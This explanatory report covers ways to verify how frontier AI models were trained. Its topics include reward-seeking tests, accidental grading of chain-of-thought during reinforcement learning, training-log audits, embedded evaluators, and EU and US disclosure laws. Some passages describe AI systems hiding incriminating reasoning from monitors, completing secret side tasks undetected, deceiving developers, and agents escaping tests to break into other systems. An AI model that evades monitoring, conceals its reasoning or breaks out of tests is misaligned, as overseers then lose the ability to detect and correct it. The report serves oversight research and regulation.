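A model can behave well throughout an audit and still have learned the wrong objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The AI learned to run to the right instead, and nobody could distinguish this from seeking the coin until the coin was somewhere else.

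Researchers have devised a similar test for whether a language model tries to please its grader instead of doing the intended task. They fine-tune the model on invented documents that describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and those of another authority, such as users or the law. Then they check whose preferences the model follows. They repeat the test on copies saved at different points during reinforcement learning, to see whether that training makes the model more likely to follow the grader.

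vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect that Højmark and colleagues had reported. This was possible because Olmo's developer published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Most commercial developers release only the final model, which can show a preference for the grader but not when it arose.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants to measure causes more directly. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This method requires measuring the training process itself, so a regulator would need the developer's help to use it.

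### Reasoning text exposed to training rewards

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a task. If the grader also sees the reasoning during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore try to keep the reasoning from the grader, but both have failed several times.

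In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating computers through their screens, doing office work and solving a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other cases. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

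OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026) reported similar mistakes affecting GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI but described a possibility that the evidence didn't exclude. The grader with access to the reasoning had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of those, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and was penalised each time, it could have learned to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitoring score stayed the same. The reviewer thought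 it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

Outsiders don't appear to have detected any of these exposures first. OpenAI found its own with a new automated system that searched past training runs. METR helped clarify what happened with Opus 4, but it worked with Anthropic and didn't rely on the released model alone. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood had praised the company for apparently keeping its reasoning text out of training rewards. Redwood cited how openly OpenAI's models described their intention to misbehave, with examples from the older model o3.

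A model's reasoning text is a poor guide to whether a grader saw it during training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doubts that the accidents are the main cause. Training on final answers or on examples written by earlier models can also change how a model reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adds pretraining and architecture as influences. In one test that asked Mythos Preview to complete a secret side task, its success at staying undetected through long reasoning rose from about 0% to 3.8%. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error contributed, even with full access to the model and its training records.

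Someone with access to the grader's inputs could have settled the question quickly by reading 100 random examples, as Redwood suggests. With 8% of episodes exposed, the chance that none of the 100 would be exposed is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 would have been harder to find this way, because 100 examples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an exposed one. For rare errors, Redwood suggests automatically changing the reasoning in many recorded attempts while keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes. An embedded evaluator could run this check, but a regulator with only the released weights couldn't, because the weights don't include the grader.

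## What training records and inside access add

A developer's records can sometimes settle questions about training that tests of the released model leave open. But a developer can forge a training log, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains. Researchers have therefore designed protocols in which the developer commits to its records during training and a verifier later repeats part of the training.

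### Repeating parts of a training run

Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to let developers prove they had trained a model that someone else claimed to own. The developer logs the data, settings and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), and the verifier repeats the training between some checkpoints. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud adapted the method for regulators in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Regulators face a harder problem because a thief wants to fake a log for less than training would cost, while a developer with something to hide might spend more on the fake than it spent on training.

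A protocol that combines their tools with those of *SciCheck* (2026) starts before training. The developer calculates hashes of its data and code. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. The developer gives the regulator only the hashes, which keep the data secret but would expose any later substitution. It also commits to the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

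During training, the developer divides the run into segments of, say, 100 steps. For each segment, it saves the starting weights and optimizer state, the list of batches, and the ending weights. It hashes these records too and publishes the result before it knows which segments the verifier will check. In *SciCheck*, the random choice of segments depends on a number that doesn't exist until after the developer publishes, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

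The developer then hands over the records for the chosen segments. The verifier compares them with the published hashes, loads the starting weights and repeats the steps. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts a segment if

‖Ŵ − W‖ / m < t.

W is the end weights in the log, Ŵ is the verifier's result, m is the average distance the two moved from the starting weights, and t is the tolerance. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.02 units apart, the error is 0.2%. If the developer had invented the end weights, the gap could be as large as the distance moved. The verifier also checks that the last checkpoint matches the released model.

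### How many segments to check

A verifier could repeat the whole run, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that checking every model this way would take as much compute as all the original training. Checking a sample takes far less. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k random segments, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about

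1 − (1 − f)^k.

This assumes that a false segment always fails the check.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 50 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

If the run has 10,000 segments, 300 checks take 3% of the training compute. For a run of 10^26 operations, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the checks would cost about $4 million, compared with about $139 million for repeating the whole run.

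Sampling is likely to catch a developer that falsified much of its log, but it will probably miss a single hidden document. If the developer trained on a pirated novel in one segment out of 10,000, checking 300 segments would have only a 3% chance of including it. Choi and colleagues accept that any efficient check will almost certainly miss changes to a few data points.

Checking more segments also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an honest segment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the tolerance, a verifier who checks 300 segments has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Before accusing anyone, the verifier should rerun the failed segment, preferably on the type of chip the developer used.

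Choi and colleagues also have a test that takes less computation and that a verifier can apply to every segment. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, before the traces fade, so the verifier measures how much the model's predictions improved during a segment, both for the texts in the log and for a set of unseen texts. Any listed texts that the developer skipped should behave like unseen texts, so about a tenth of them should show as little improvement as the bottom tenth of the unseen texts. If 2% of all the listed texts show that little improvement, the developer skipped at most about 20% of them.

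In experiments on small language models, the full set of checks caught every published type of fake log and could add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. The fading effect was clearer in a model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. But regulators more often want to find texts that the developer used and didn't list, and for that they still have to repeat segments of the training run, because the low-compute test looks for listed texts that weren't used.

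### Weaknesses of training logs

Jia and colleagues' original method used a rule to choose which segments to check, and later researchers found ways to fake logs that passed. Choosing the segments at random after the commitment removes that weakness. A developer could also pick convenient starting weights, or make up data that pushes the weights wherever it wants. The simplest fake is to claim that training started from the finished weights. The commitment to a seed and a data order is meant to prevent all of these.

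The tolerance is harder to fix. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that it must be larger than the error between honest repeats but much smaller than the distance between separate training runs. Suliman and colleagues' low-precision forgeries show that no tolerance can catch every fake. Early commitment helps because the developer would have to prepare the forgery during training rather than after an accusation.

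Storing checkpoints is a practical problem. A checkpoint from which a verifier can restart training needs about 12 bytes per weight, for the weight and two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 4.9 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would take 49 petabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by drawing the sample at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data) and letting the developer delete the other checkpoints. Developers of large language models often make only about one pass, so they would need to commit and delete checkpoints several times during that pass.

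Choi and colleagues describe their methods as "not provably robust". The verifier must also see the training data and weights, and the researchers leave the problem of keeping these confidential to future work.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle let a developer prove how it trained a model without showing anyone the data. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that running a stated training algorithm on that dataset produces that model. The proof could establish facts that regulators can't infer from the weights, such as whether the developer added the noise that differential privacy requires.

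*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the model came from the committed dataset, then answers an auditor's questions and proves each answer. For example, an auditor working for a publisher could get a reliable count of the pages from the publisher's website in the dataset without seeing any other page.

The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Proofs of differentially private training can take around 100 hours even for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Large language models have far more weights than these classifiers, and Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the training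 of such models step by step with current techniques.

A developer can prove how well a finished model performs. The developer first commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them. The proofs took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. An auditor could check a proof in less than half a second. These times come from separate measurements of a model's main operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

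Such a proof would prevent a developer from falsifying the log-probabilities that many tests rely on. An auditor could get a verified score for a disputed novel, for example, without seeing the weights. But a high score would be open to the same objections as in any other membership test. The proof also doesn't establish how the developer trained the model, even though the system's full name includes "Proof of Training".

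### Undisclosed runs and mislabelled data

Even a perfect proof covers only the run that the developer declares. A developer could secretly train a model on pirated books, use it to write a million synthetic documents, and then train the released model on those documents while keeping a flawless log. Every segment of the log would pass, and the declared compute would leave out the secret run.

Someone has to watch the hardware to find a hidden run. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist derive a way to detect developers who split up or modify their workloads to avoid regulation, based on what cloud providers could realistically observe. A developer with its own data centres has no outside provider to observe it.

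A hash or a proof of training cannot show where a file came from. If a company scrapes a news site and labels the file "licensed", the proof will still show only that the company trained on that file. To check the source, an inspector would need the licence, the payment records or the download logs.

### What evaluators can learn inside a company

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's answers. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model misbehave instead of guessing, and can fine-tune it to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Documents, code, data and the company's own test results help the auditor decide what to test. The researchers also thought that companies could limit the security risks with technical, physical and legal safeguards,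 and that auditors should always say what access they had.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research notes that evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its public release, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. Apollo says that testing the final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

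METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far of what inside access adds. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. An outsider could hardly have ruled that out, because outside estimates of Anthropic's compute are so uncertain.

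Evaluators with private information have also disagreed with the company. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing response as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

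The evaluators still depend on the company to show them the right records. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels to make this limitation visible, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. The top level is not yet achievable, so even a favourable report from embedded evaluators shouldn't count as proof that the company hid nothing.

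### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI set

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

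A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each with a narrower task. According to the plans quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts and monitoring records, and Goodfire will study the models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

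Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain its working conditions and their limitations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

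| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected checkpoints, training data, records and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

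Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This should prevent mistakes, but it gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can report from interviews. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Its unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

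Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. For questions about training, Apollo's and METR's access is probably more useful than Transluce's, because it includes training checkpoints and records.

### Auditing a company's compute logs

A log of the chip-hours used in each training run would replace most of the guesses in outside estimates of compute, and could settle many questions about whether a model crosses a compute threshold. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies keep such a log for all their computing, as a way to verify that a company has slowed its research. The same records would help regulators enforce compute thresholds.

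For each piece of work, the company would record the chip-hours, type of chip, time and person responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the datasets and any other jobs they started. The company would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, decide which work makes its models more capable, and estimate how much capacity stood idle. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

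In one example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities, and in another, a company that is slowing down spends 20%. A company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it claims don't improve capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If it had misclassified 10% of that compute, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project, but the chance would be only 45% if it had misclassified 2%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as misclassified from its description.

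Dean and Larsen say this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company might use outside computing power that isn't in its log, or misclassify its research, without explicitly lying. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. That figure is a claim about what a future system could achieve and doesn't come from a real audit.

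An error of 6% would be small enough to distinguish 20% from 66% but much too large to rule out a secret training run. If the 6% applies to total compute, as many as 4 × 10^26 of the roughly 7 × 10^27 operations that Anthropic's quarterly bill could buy might be unexplained, which is four times California's threshold.

Anthropic has published figures for how it divides its compute. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that embedded evaluators would monitor such measures. But Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

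### Trade secrets, independence and cost

Companies have reason to keep details of their training methods secret, since a competitor could use them to catch up. But redactions mean that readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. METR was allowed to say when Anthropic removed something important, and it listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Readers know where evidence is missing, though they can't judge that evidence for themselves.

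Redactions don't always matter this much. METR ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in the later report. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the unredacted version or the missing information, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Anthropic had given METR the material voluntarily, so the committee couldn't rely on METR's agreement to get it. A regulator with a legal power to inspect would be in a stronger position. It could also read the evidence in confidence, which would protect trade secrets without letting the company decide what the regulator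 sees.

Evaluators can depend on a developer even when they take no money from it. METR took no money from Anthropic and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but both need the companies' permission to do their work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff in advance. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down.

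Inspection costs little compared with training. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Repeating even 300 segments of a very large run might cost a few million dollars, plus the developer's spending on storage and engineering. Timing is the harder constraint. An inspector can interview staff and read ordinary logs after training, but a developer can't commit to its records retrospectively, so a regulator that wants to verify a training run this way has to require the commitments before the run begins.

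## Legal powers to demand information

METR could see Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed to show them. A law can require a developer to report a training choice, answer questions about it or give inspectors access. These powers matter most for facts that no test of the released model can establish.

### Reporting compute to the European Commission

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must then document how it trained the model. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm, and the developer must notify the Commission.

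The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when its model crosses the threshold or when it learns that the model will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the Commission should hear about some models before training ends, while outsiders still have no model to test. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it still has to notify the Commission.

If a developer stays silent, the Commission can classify the model itself. It can also rely on technical criteria other than compute, as Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains. To act on compute alone, it would need good evidence that the model crossed the threshold, which outside estimates often can't provide.

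The European Commission's (2025) guidelines let developers estimate compute from either chip time or a count of operations. Developers must keep records of their method, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold, without breaking the accuracy rule. This margin leaves doubt about whether a model is over the threshold only when the reported figure is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. An outsider whose estimates have an error factor of 4.7 would be in doubt for any estimate between 2.1 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^25. An inspector with basic facts about the chips and the length of the training run could usually estimate compute to within 30% too.

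One company's undisclosed training compute can also determine another company's duties. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. The company doing the fine-tuning often can't find out the original figure, so the guidelines provide fixed thresholds to use instead. For a model with systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

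### What developers must document

Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training compute, the source and selection of the data, the training methods, and what the model is designed to optimise for. Outsiders struggle to infer two of these, the number of parameters and the data sources. The documentation should also mention differential privacy if the developer used it, since that is a training method.

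Developers must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, on request. They don't have to publish it or submit it routinely, so the Commission could remain unaware of a model's training objective for years if it never asked. Developers of free, open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

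The summary of training content is public, so publishers and authors see it at the same time as the regulator. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, and most also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. The owner of a small news site outside that 10% can't tell from the summary whether the developer used its articles. Developers can also report the amount of text in very broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. An analyst who used that band to calculate training compute could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

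Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025, so a missing summary for one of those models isn't yet a violation.

### How the Commission investigates

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can evaluate the model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

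Neither article provides for unannounced searches of a company's offices or servers. The Commission can ask for training logs, but it depends on the developer to find them and hand over the right ones. A developer can withhold a log without the Commission knowing that the log exists.

The Act tries to discourage this with fines. The text in force, on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is the same for violating the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it falsely, ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested, and refusing access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the developer and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments incorporated into the Act's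 July 2026 text, left the limit unchanged.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million for a false compute figure, even if the model complied with every other rule. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* gives a lower limit for false answers to national authorities, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The higher limit makes sense for general-purpose models because the Commission relies heavily on what their developers tell it.

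### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, companies risk a fine for answering a "simple request" falsely, but not for ignoring it. Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't make that distinction, so an AI developer that ignored a request under Article 91 would risk a fine.

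Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the companies but said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

More than 30 developers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some of the copyright questions went to companies that hadn't published training summaries or joined voluntary talks with the AI Office. The Commission could find these companies without testing a model, because anyone can see that a public document is missing. It is much harder to notice that a published summary leaves out a dataset.

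The safety questions followed incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The two companies had already volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, possibly because its duties mostly concern models on the European market, while the agents escaped from tests.

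The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone under Article 101 so far.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Unlike the EU, California doesn't require developers to report their training compute. A developer that believes its model is below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations can publish nothing, and the state's Attorney General would have to show that the model was above the threshold before enforcing the law.

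The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total number of operations but, unlike the European rules, doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that passed 10^26 operations only because it generated synthetic data could reasonably argue that the law doesn't cover its model.

Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets from the published versions, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years, which at least preserves evidence for a later investigation.

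SB 53 has few requirements about how safe a model must be, so it relies heavily on its ban on false statements. Developers can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and large developers also can't make them about whether they follow their own safety plans. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for making false statements, failing to provide required documents, failing to report incidents or breaking their own safety plans.

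New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027 with the same compute threshold and similar duties. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include false statements. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on safety plans and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

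Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Most of the incidents covered involve actual harm, but the state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. These reports describe what a model did and may include little about how the developer trained it, but they give investigators a reason to ask.

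### Who can report a developer

SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. A risk analyst who reported that the company had hidden a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be covered. An engineer who reported downloading pirated books for training probably wouldn't be, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act contains no comparable protection, so employees in New York also depend on general employment law.

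The European AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool, as well as channels for complaints and for reports from companies that build on other developers' models. These companies may notice when a model's behaviour doesn't match its documentation, but only insiders are likely to know about an undeclared training run.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a summary of the datasets used to develop it, regardless of how much compute went into training. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data and the approximate number of data points. It must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

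xAI, the developer of Grok, challenged the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that publishing this information would destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation, that the state was compelling it to speak, and that the law was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had relied too much on hypothetical examples and hadn't shown that its own datasets were unusual. A developer in this position has to reveal something about its data to show why it shouldn't have to reveal it, though it can ask to do so confidentially.

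The summary that AB 2013 requires is general enough that a developer may be able to comply without naming any particular book or website. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. The state could easily identify a developer that published nothing, but would find it hard to challenge one that published a vague summary.

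| Law | Hidden choice that triggers a duty | Who learns of it first | If the developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | Compute above 10^25 | European Commission | The Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Compute above about 10^23 | The AI Office, but only if it asks | Refusing a request can bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
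| EU AI Act, training summary | Compute above about 10^23 | The public | The gap is visible, and the Commission can impose a fine |
| SB 53 | Compute above 10^26 | Possibly nobody, since the law doesn't require the figure | The state must show that the law covers the model, then can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Compute above 10^26 | Possibly nobody, for the same reason | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
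| AB 2013 | None, as it covers any generative AI system offered to Californians | The public | The gap is visible, but the law sets no penalty |

In June 2026, members of Congress published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a document from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, listed AB 2013 among the affected laws. Other members want national rules for disclosing how developers build and train their models. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) describes their March bill.

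### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the proposals differ mainly in who would inspect the models and when.

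| Proposal | Who would inspect | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet federal standards before internal or external use |

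Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, the government would get most of its information from private inspectors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license these inspectors and set rules on their conflicts of interest and reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. How much the inspectors could learn about training would depend on those rules, and especially on whether they could read compute logs or only test finished models.

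The July version would also create a public register of large developers and require them to tell the government who owns them. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that developers would have 72 hours to report incidents, and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident wouldn't need to involve any harm. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A daily penalty is well suited to punishing a failure to report, because the violation continues until the developer reports, and the penalty could reach $100 million after 100 days.

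The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct view, because its evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The regulator could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. If those inputs included compute, the government would need the companies' records to check compliance.

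*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises the bill's outside checks and civil penalties. Emergency powers to stop a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Developers could release several generations of models in that time without having to commit to training records that a later inspector could verify.

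### Why a separate penalty for false answers helps

Proving that a developer gave a false answer can be easier than proving the violation it conceals. Courts disagree about when training on copyrighted books is legal. But if a developer tells a regulator that it never used a certain novel, and its model then reproduces almost the whole book, the regulator can prove the answer was false without settling the copyright question.

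Partial evidence also becomes more useful once a developer has given an answer. A planted canary can refute a developer's claim to have used none of a publisher's articles, even though it can't show how many the developer used. Similarly, a lower bound of 2 × 10^25 operations contradicts a report of 9 × 10^24, even with the 30% margin, though it doesn't establish the true figure.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has used a forbidden dataset. The fine is €100 million, and there is a 10% chance that the regulator will ever prove the violation, so the expected fine is €10 million. The regulator then asks whether the developer used the dataset, and can impose a further €100 million for refusing to answer or lying. The developer has three options:

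- If it refuses, the regulator can fine it €100 million immediately, and the expected total is €110 million.
- If it admits the violation, it pays €100 million.
- If it lies, it has a 10% chance of paying €200 million, an expected cost of €20 million.

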